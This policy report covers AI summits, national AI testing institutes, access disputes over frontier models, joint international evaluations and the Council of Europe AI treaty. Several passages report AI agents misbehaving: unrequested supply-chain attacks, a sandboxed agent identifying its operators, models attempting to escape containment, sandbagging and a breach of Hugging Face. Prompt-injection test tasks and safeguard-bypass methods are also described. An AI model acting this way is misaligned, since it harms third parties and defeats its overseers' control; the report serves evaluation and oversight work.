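Britain announced its testing institute a week before the Bletchley summit, building on a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year. The United States announced its own during the summit, but President Biden had already ordered federal work on AI testing. Both countries would probably have created something similar within a year or so without the summit. The network that links the institutes is easier to credit to the summits, because governments agreed on the plan for it in Seoul and no other forum was about to produce one.

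The *International AI Safety Report* is the clearest success. Sunak proposed the panel behind it a week before the Bletchley summit, where every country present agreed to it and promised to nominate experts. The UN did not create its own scientific panel until August 2025. Without the summit, scientists would still have written reviews, but probably not one with advisers from about 30 governments, including China's.

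Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul summit. These companies would very likely have had frameworks anyway, but they too had faced some summit pressure. British officials had encouraged developers to publish safety policies before the Bletchley summit, according to a statement to the UK Parliament.

The slower companies, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, all published their frameworks in the eight days ending on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The deadline very likely mattered, though they might have published something eventually without it. The frameworks also gave lawmakers something to build on. California now requires large developers to publish one, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for one. So a voluntary promise made in Seoul led some companies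 to do what a law later required, though legislators might have had the same idea from the early frameworks alone.

The testing agreement at Bletchley did less than Sunak hoped. Politico reported in April 2024, according to Computer Weekly, that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's institute the pre-release access they had agreed to. In September 2026 The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cited reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The institute tested many models between those reports, but it had to get access from each company separately.

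The investment totals from Paris and New Delhi are the weakest claimed benefit of hosting. Companies choose where to build data centres mainly for power, land, customers and tax, and they like to save their announcements for events with a head of government. A summit may speed up a permit or tip a close decision, but very little of the $250 billion for India is likely to have depended on it.

The summits seem to have worked best when the host asked for one specific thing, from people who could deliver it, by the next meeting. The Seoul frameworks and the scientific report both came from requests like this, but the Paris and New Delhi declarations did not.

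### Geneva in June 2027, Manchester in November

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, a member of its government confirmed in July (digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* (2026)). The Swiss government had decided by January 2026 it was willing to host, and had secured the money and worked closely with India on the preparations (Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026)). President Guy Parmelin wants to focus on international law and commonly accepted rules, and has urged smaller nations to organise so that a few powers don't decide everything, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

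Britain plans to use the G20 instead of another summit in the series. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would put AI at the heart of Britain's presidency and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026)). The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026)).

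On 30 November he set out four "guardrails" for the proposed Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from people who would misuse it. The MP Liam Byrne, who questioned him that day, wrote that a parliamentary report on AI safety from two weeks earlier had contained many of the same principles (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

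The second and third guardrails are the easiest to turn into duties, because a government can check whether a company reported an incident or let an inspector in. They also overlap with what Macron obtained in Paris three weeks earlier, so British negotiators have a text to start from. The first is an aim that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. According to The Straits Times, the AI Security Institute told Burnham there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

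The G20 adopts its declarations by consensus, so the United States and China will each have a veto in practice. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press report on Burnham's plan. If he still thinks so in a year, Britain will have to choose between a compact that demands little enough for the United States to sign and a stronger text that a smaller group signs outside the G20's formal declaration.

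Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until November 2027. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain and Canada had already agreed in October to develop compatible security standards (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)). To repeat what worked in Seoul, Britain could ask developers to adopt those standards by a fixed date before the Manchester summit and publish a list of the companies that did.

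## Setting up a testing institute and getting access to models

Britain's plan for the G20 relies on the expertise of its AI Security Institute (AISI), but no law requires a company to let AISI test a model. A government can write a mandate for its own testing institute, fund and staff it, and build secure computing without foreign approval. But access to unreleased models depends on the developers and, as Britain discovered in September 2026, on their home government.

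### Mandate and legal status

AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it what its director called a "clearer, more focused remit". It now concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. A state body has an advantage over private evaluators in these fields because it can use national-security information in its tests, as AISI argued in October 2024.

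The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name came after an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

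CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assess rival countries' systems and help industry write voluntary standards. CAISSI must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign ministry that wants evidence for a new regulation can therefore expect limited help from CAISSI, even if their scientists work well together.

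Neither institute has a founding statute or the power to give orders to developers. A government can set up such a body within weeks and change it just as quickly. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

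Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish again where possible (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). He pointed out that an executive order of 2 June had required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the country's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The halt either didn't last or didn't cover Chinese models. CAISI later published an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and in July CAISI and AISI jointly published one of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

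### Money, staff and secure computing

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that each technical employee at a testing institute costs about $350,000 a year in total, and expects one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. If a government hired 50 technical staff and six support staff at the same rate, the payroll would be $19.6 million. IFP adds 10% for overheads, then adds 10% of the new total for outside contracts and 8% for computing, which brings the cost to about $25 million a year.

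That is close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal American centre needs. The centre would need $84 million to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it. CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, including part of a two-year loan. Transformer puts AISI's funding at nearly $90 million, almost six times as much, and says AISI has more than three times the staff.

The 8% for computing is probably too low for an institute that tests AI agents. AISI has found that agents do better when they can use more computing power during a test. An institute that limits its spending on computing may report that a model can't do something when an attacker with a bigger budget could make it succeed.

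Pay is a harder problem than the total budget. IFP's estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and senior researchers would need special permission to earn more. AISI also pays less than private companies, but it advertises other benefits, including large computing resources and "priority access to top models". An institute that lost access to models could therefore lose some of its researchers too.

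The institute also needs computers that can contain the models it tests. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people download and trust. AISI disclosed the incident itself, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

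Earlier, in April, AISI's engineers had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. Despite their first countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A new institute should begin with less dangerous tests, since even the best-funded one has these problems.

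New institutes can run evaluations with Inspect, AISI's free program, instead of writing their own. Several other national institutes use it, including the American one. In June 2026 AISI also published an engineering playbook that organisations can use as a plan for "building their own AISI". The playbook can't provide the guards, cleared staff or isolated networks that might persuade a developer to share an unreleased model.

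### Four kinds of access

A test result means little unless the reader knows what kind of access the testers had to the model. This applies, for example, when an institute tests whether a model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network.

The testers could start with the website or programming interface (API) that customers use. A government can buy this access, but usually only after the model's release, when criminals can buy it too. If the model helps the testers plan the attack, they have found a real danger. A refusal is weak evidence of safety because it shows only that the safeguards withstood the methods they tried, and in February 2026 AISI published an automated way of getting round the safeguards of even the best-defended systems.

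Developers often give the American centre, CAISI, models with their safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can then measure what a model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards or stolen it. If they also have the protected version, they can compare the two to see how well the safeguards work.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, it completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). This is good evidence of a worrying tendency in the underlying model, but it doesn't show how often the released version would do the same.

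Access to a model's internals lets testers examine the numbers that make up the model and the activity inside it as it works. They can then look for signs that the model recognises a test or is deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. They can also retrain it to bring out hidden skills. In late 2025 AISI tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging. These techniques are new, so a clean result would make a safety claim more believable but would not prove it. Developers are reluctant to grant this access because the model's files are among their most valuable secrets.

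The last kind of access is to the developer's own safety evidence, such as training records, monitoring logs, incident reports and safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Without this evidence, outsiders can learn little about how a company handles models it never releases.

An institute could request the results of a company's own containment tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape the systems that contain them. A tester who saw the results would know far more about OpenAI's containment than one who had only questioned the model. But the company decides what to record and could leave out embarrassing results. AISI has reduced this problem a little by testing some companies' internal monitoring systems itself.

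Any institute can get the first three kinds of access to open-weight models without permission. A small country can therefore do serious work on Chinese open models, or on how models behave in its own language, before any developer agrees to share an unreleased model.

### How the institutes compare

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so it employs lawyers and policy officials as well as technical staff. Australia's AI Safety Institute is smaller and began work in 2026. It signed an agreement with AISI in May to work on evaluation methods and share research.

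| | UK: AISI | US: CAISSI | EU AI Office | Australia: AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total | More than 125 in 2025, including non-technical staff | Small team |
| Budget | Roughly $80–90 million a year | About $15 million in 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget; about €9 million set aside for outside testing help | A$29.9 million to set it up |
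| Power to demand a model | None | None | Yes, backed by fines | None |
| Published evaluations | Many, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Over 40 evaluations completed by May 2026; published ones include DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Few or none on individual models | Few so far |

AISI has the strongest public record of testing, although it has no legal power over developers. The EU AI Office does have that power, but its record is much weaker. CAISI, the American centre, has the companies on its own territory. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*) and added new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But Transformer noticed that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities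 found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This doesn't prove that CAISI's testers are worse, because it may have reported its findings privately.

China divides this work among several bodies. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, represents the country in talks with foreign institutes. It is a network of universities and research organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and can't compel developers to do anything. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has since August 2023 required security assessments and registration for public AI services that could influence public opinion.

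Chinese companies face an official check before releasing a model that their British and American competitors don't. But the check deals mainly with banned content and personal data, so China's approval of a model isn't evidence that it can't help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Research by bodies such as the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published evaluations of frontier risks, is more relevant to those dangers.

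### The 2026 dispute over British access

The Commerce Department formally made the June decision to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier, and its findings seem to have had little influence. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

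Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, was available only to a group of American organisations. The company said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, both in the US and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a September letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

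Both sides had put the main facts on the record up to this point. On 24 September, Politico reported an unannounced White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* adds that Politico granted both anonymity.

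The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with his account, since American agencies could have tested the model first.

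A British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). OpenAI declined to comment, and the British government publicly stressed close cooperation without confirming or denying the request. The request very probably happened, because unnamed officials in both governments described it and Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 is consistent with it. Its exact terms are much less certain. The companies would have been legally free to refuse a request, though they might have feared angering the White House.

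Britain then lobbied for a change. AI minister Kanishka Narayan later said that he and his colleagues had worked with the US government and the developers at the UN General Assembly and at a gathering King Charles hosted for developers at Dumfries House in Scotland. He said the King's event had helped secure the breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

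Narayan's example was Gemini, which Google makes, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't list the other models, so his statement doesn't establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express also pointed out that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, and Narayan spoke of working to "retain" access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, and the interruption may have been longer, since the White House must have made its request before Politico heard of it. When Bloomberg asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

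### Goodwill or a legal right

Britain has never given AISI a legal right to test models. Rishi Sunak said in October 2023 that his government would not rush to regulate, because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The Labour government that followed promised in 2024 to put legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but AISI still had no power to compel access in November 2026. Burnham now talks of finding a "sweet spot" between encouraging AI development and making its use safe.

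Sunak's reason is weaker now, partly because the government understands frontier models much better after three years of AISI's testing than it did in 2023. A duty to provide access also would not require ministers to decide in advance what a safe model looks like.

Some arguments favour relying on companies' goodwill over legal compulsion. De Zoete credits AISI's "trusted relationships" with letting it test models that are much more capable than earlier ones. A company that wants free expert advice may volunteer a version without safeguards, explain odd results and fix problems before release, while one under legal compulsion may provide only what the law requires and involve its lawyers. Voluntary agreements can also change as quickly as the models do.

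But companies can refuse to give access voluntarily, or withdraw it later. An institute that fears losing access may also soften a critical report or delay it until after a product launch. AISI has published unflattering results about OpenAI's models, so it hasn't simply given in to this pressure, but outsiders can't know what it has left out. A legal right to access would make the institute less dependent on the companies' approval and would also apply to reluctant developers.

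A British law would have been of limited help in September, because the main obstacle was the White House. If an American request had conflicted with British law, a company could have delayed its launch in Britain. A rule for models on sale in Britain wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. Britain could write a broader rule, but it would struggle to enforce one against a company that kept the model in the United States.

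American law could do much more, since most of the leading developers are in the United States. Congress would have to decide separately whether the institute can obtain a model, whether the developer must act on its findings and whether anyone can stop a release. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would put CAISI's existing role into law. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but would not force them to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer. A developer could comply and still release a model that its auditor considered dangerous.

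For now, both governments are trying to influence developers through technical guidance. On 12 October, the day Narayan confirmed British access, AISI published "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development". The paper sets out the practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need and how AISI will work with industry and others to develop them. That month the American agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, including confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government.

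Such guidance is useful even to a government that prefers legislation, because a parliament can make a practice mandatory once several companies have shown that it works. Britain could start with a narrow law requiring companies to notify AISI before they sell a frontier model there and to offer AISI a version without safeguards. Companies that already do this voluntarily would need to change little.

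## Testing models together with other governments

Before governments treat test results as shared evidence, they need to know whether a difference between two institutes' scores comes from the model or from the way each institute tested it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, has run three joint tests to work on this problem. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

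### How a joint test works

The third exercise, from July 2025, is the most detailed example. One part, led by Singapore, dealt with AI agents that commit fraud or leak sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the members chose fraud partly because criminals were already using AI to write phishing emails, and leaks because AI assistants increasingly handle private data. The members tested two models as agents, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one.

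The members took most of the tasks from public collections and rewrote chat questions as instructions, so that "how can I do this" became "do this for me". In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. All the tools were simulated, so an agent that followed the planted instruction moved no real money.

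People and machines then translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, and native speakers checked the results. The tools were harder to translate because they consist of code, which programmers in many countries write partly in English, and the members tried to follow local habits. Seah and colleagues list collections containing 158 tasks, so the roughly 1,500 tasks in the Network's summary must be almost entirely the same tasks in nine languages.

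The institutes also have to choose the settings before a test starts. In the other part of the July exercise, on hacking, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two models in parallel. They all started with ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and the same temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Each institute then changed some of these settings to see what difference they made.

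For the fraud and leak tasks, two other models judged the agents, and human reviewers checked their verdicts. The reviewers read each agent's stated reasoning and its use of tools as well as its final answer. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, but it failed if it refused a harmless one or, in some tasks, if it couldn't work the tools. A pass rate of 40% therefore doesn't mean the agent did harm in the other 60% of cases.

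Finally, the members compare their logs (the full records of what the models did) and agree on what to publish. They named the models in the first two exercises but called those in the third Models A to F. This kept attention on the methods, but it also means a ministry can't use the results to choose between products.

### The three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
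| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore (fraud and leaks), United Kingdom (hacking) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four tested, two used as judges; all anonymous |
| Languages | 14 in one of three tests | Ten | Nine |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, hacking | Fraud, leaks, hacking |
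| Scores | Mathematics: 94.8–96.4%; reading: 73.3–82.7 out of 100 | Highest safety pass rate about 99% | Highest safety pass rate for any language: 57% for one agent, 35% for the other |

The members chose easy tests for the first exercise because they wanted to practise working together. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their results still differed at first: Singapore measured 89.9% on the mathematics problems and the United States 96.4%, although both had given the model the same eight worked examples. After sharing code and logs, the institutes traced the gap to the software that extracted the model's final answer and to limits on the length of its output. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

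The American and British testers deliberately gave the model different instructions on the reading test. The Americans gave it detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. The British gave it basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. Both scores are valid, but the first is a better guide to what the model can do for a skilled user, and the second to what an ordinary user would get.

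For the hacking tests in February 2025, the members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which made the results quicker to review. They also translated about 6,000 prompts for the other tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how human reviewers found mistakes in the automated grading, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. But the reviewers sometimes interpreted the same answer differently despite detailed guides, and some languages had only a few reviewers.

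Automated judges were no more reliable in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reported that one judge disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and that they were too lenient in most languages. The agents passed far less often than the models had in the February chat tests. Part of that drop may be real, but the tasks and models were different, so the two pass rates are not closely comparable.

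The scores from the July exercise are now out of date. In that exercise, doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes in hacking. On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 2.5 million would have stopped the model very early, and AISI would have recorded a failure. The Network advised testers to set the limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping, and to check where that point is for a comparable model. That advice is still good, although the original limit is now too low.

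A government thinking of joining an exercise should also look at who did which work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded every member's role and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from reviewing answers to writing ten of the fraud tasks, along with their tools. Its staff are credited as co-authors, but there is no record that they ran a model.

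Writing test tasks is useful, and a Kenyan team will know more about fraud in Kenya than a London team. But writing tasks doesn't give Kenya the computing power or practice to repeat the test by itself. A small state could ask to run at least part of the next exercise on its own computers, using an open-weight model.

### When two scores differ

Suppose an agreement requires extra safeguards once a model succeeds on 65% of a set of hacking tasks. Two governments' institutes run 50 tasks each. The first finds 30 successes (60%) and the second finds 36 (72%), so only the second institute's government thinks the model has crossed the threshold.

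Assume that the tasks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the result of another. The standard error measures how much the gap between the scores would typically vary by chance:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 0.094, or 9.4 percentage points

The 12-point gap is only about 1.3 standard errors. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. With 300 tasks in each test, the standard error falls to 3.8 points and the same gap is about 3.1 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 500, so the institutes should look for another cause.

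In February 2025 the Network recorded 800 attempts at one set of hacking challenges, with each of 40 tasks attempted ten times in each of two languages. Repeating the tasks gives a better estimate of how well the model does on those 40, but much less information about how it would do on 40 others.

Running more tasks also doesn't correct an error that always pushes the score in the same direction. Suppose the model actually succeeds on 60% of tasks, but the second institute's automated grader accepts 30% of the failures as successes. That institute will report 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 72%. With 10,000 tasks each, the gap between the institutes' scores would be about 18 standard errors, which would look like overwhelming evidence that the model performed differently in the two tests, even though the grader caused the whole gap.

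A broken tool can instead lower a model's score. If a model could solve 72% of the tasks but a fault blocks one in six of those, the institute will report 60%. In July 2025 the agents ran into software bugs on 13–40% of the hacking tasks they failed, although they could still have solved those tasks in other ways. Errors can also help a model. In AISI's December test, a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

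Prompts can have a large effect too. The British and American reading scores differed by 9.4 points, and the reported margins of error were below half a point, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The two institutes can narrow down the cause of the gap by exchanging logs and grading each other's. If the gap disappears when both use the same grader, the grader caused it. If it remains, they can exchange prompts, and then tools. This takes time, and each side has to show the other its mistakes, which is easier when the institutes already know each other well.

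### Agreements between two institutes

Two governments can also arrange tests together. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, in which they planned to align their methods, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test on a public model. Later that year their institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They examined the models' skills in biology, hacking and software development. They also tested Claude's safeguards and often got past them with publicly known methods.

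The institutes published the Claude report about four weeks after the model went on sale, and the o1 report about two weeks after. The developers could use the findings before release, but the public couldn't. Neither report gave an overall verdict on whether the model was safe.

The partnership continued with the joint assessment of Kimi K3, but the American side has become less predictable. Officials recently asked staff at the American centre to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings. Such interference could make it harder to publish a joint report that embarrassed an American company, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

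South Korea and Singapore ran a smaller test on data leaks by AI agents in ordinary office work and customer service. In *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*, Werner (2026) reported in January that the agents still risked leaking data by accident when nobody was trying to trick them. Two institutes can choose a narrow question like this without waiting for eight other members. In November 2026, Adan and colleagues counted only the same three published exercises by the whole Network, so most of the newer joint work has been in pairs.

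Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, building on an agreement from May 2024. Besides the work on compatible standards, the Cabinet Office announced regular exchanges on new capabilities, emerging risks and testing methods. The two governments will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests, but they have not named a model or set a date for a first test.

They also plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This may be the most valuable part of the agreement, because a test that shows exactly how a model could help build a weapon is too dangerous to publish, and governments may not want to share it with all ten members of the Network. But Kenya, Japan, Singapore and most of Europe would depend on what the Five Eyes countries chose to tell them.

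### From safety to measurement

The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after its members met in San Diego. Its new name is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The coordinator helps shape the shared work but can't give other members orders. Britain's main task for 2026 was to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance.

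UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists some basic principles that the members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain their results are. Ordinary testing often falls short of even these. The members and companies at the meeting did not settle whether a test should always come with a risk model, meaning an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to real harm.

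The Network, now known by the initials NAAIMES, published its first guidance in July 2026, when it met in Seoul alongside a large machine learning conference. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring. Its main advice on comparability is to score every model the same way, but to decide how far to standardise prompts based on the test's purpose. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may need a different prompt for each model.

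Some of the advice responds directly to problems from the joint exercises:

- Check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample.
- Keep the full logs, with the model version, provider and settings.
- Start with small runs to catch bugs before paying for a full test.
- Don't use the same tasks to improve a prompt and to report the final score.

The last rule can require a lot of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to adjust the test and keeping 20–30% for the final score. An institute with 50 tasks would have only 10 to 15 left for the final score. With 15, the standard error of a 60% score is almost 13 points. To report on 300 tasks while keeping 30% for the final score, the institute would need 1,000 in total. An institute with many tasks can use a smaller share for adjustment.

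One can reasonably argue that the Network has retreated from safety. The British announcement of its change includes the word "safety" only in the old name and instead covers public trust and the adoption of AI. Other bodies were dropping the word at the same time. The American standards agency removed it from the name of its AI consortium in 2026, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as "continuing a shift" under President Trump.

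The contents of the guidance are better evidence of a retreat than the name. The Network left out tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, measures of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Governments need these tests to assess misuse and loss of control. The Australian government published the guidance on 24 July, less than two weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Network could hardly have planned for the breach, but its own third exercise had covered agents a year earlier.

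The other view is that a body like this is well suited to measurement. The Network has no legal powers, its members disagree about regulation, and its three best-known institutes once got different results when testing school mathematics. Until institutes can measure the same thing in the same way, a capability threshold in an agreement will mean different things in different countries. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls the Network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits. She compares the present situation to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests.

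A technical agenda also makes it easier for the United States to stay in the Network. The American institute is not listed as a participant in the July 2025 exercise, but it hosted the San Diego meeting five months later, and the guidance draws heavily on an American draft. NIST (2026) described the American centre's role in the Network as advocating for US interests and for rigorous measurement. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, so a network with a clearer safety mission but no American member would probably have had less influence on how those developers test.

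On balance, the new name describes what the Network was already doing. In 2024, under the old name, its members wrote that their first test was not meant to produce results about safety. The guidance's omission of agents is more worrying, because agents caused the most serious incidents of 2026. Members plan to write about agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Their guidance on agents will be better evidence of the Network's new direction than the change of name.

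### What a joint test cannot do

The Network can't stop a company from releasing a model, and its members don't have to act on a bad result. In February 2025 the members added a warning that their results did not show whether a model was unsafe or fit for release. The three models named in the first two exercises were already public, so the tests could not have prevented their release.

Joint testing doesn't by itself give governments access to unreleased models. If Britain can't get a model, it can't share it with Canada, and an institute that has access may need the developer's permission before sharing its results with others.

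Ten institutes that use the same tasks can all miss the same danger, and their close agreement may make the result look more certain than it is. They could reduce this risk by standardising some tests and having each institute design others independently.

Governments can make joint tests more useful by deciding beforehand how they would respond to each possible result. The French institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. For example, ministers could agree that if two institutes both find that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, each government will warn its hospitals and power companies within a day. Governments would not need authority over the developer to do this.

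## Joining a binding agreement

A government that wants to go beyond joint tests and voluntary commitments can join the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, is an organisation of 46 states that protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified the convention, so it was not in force.

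### Negotiation and signature

The Council's members began negotiating in earnest in spring 2023. Eleven other states, including Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States, took part as observers. China, India and Russia were absent. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews, found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks, although the Americans had no vote.

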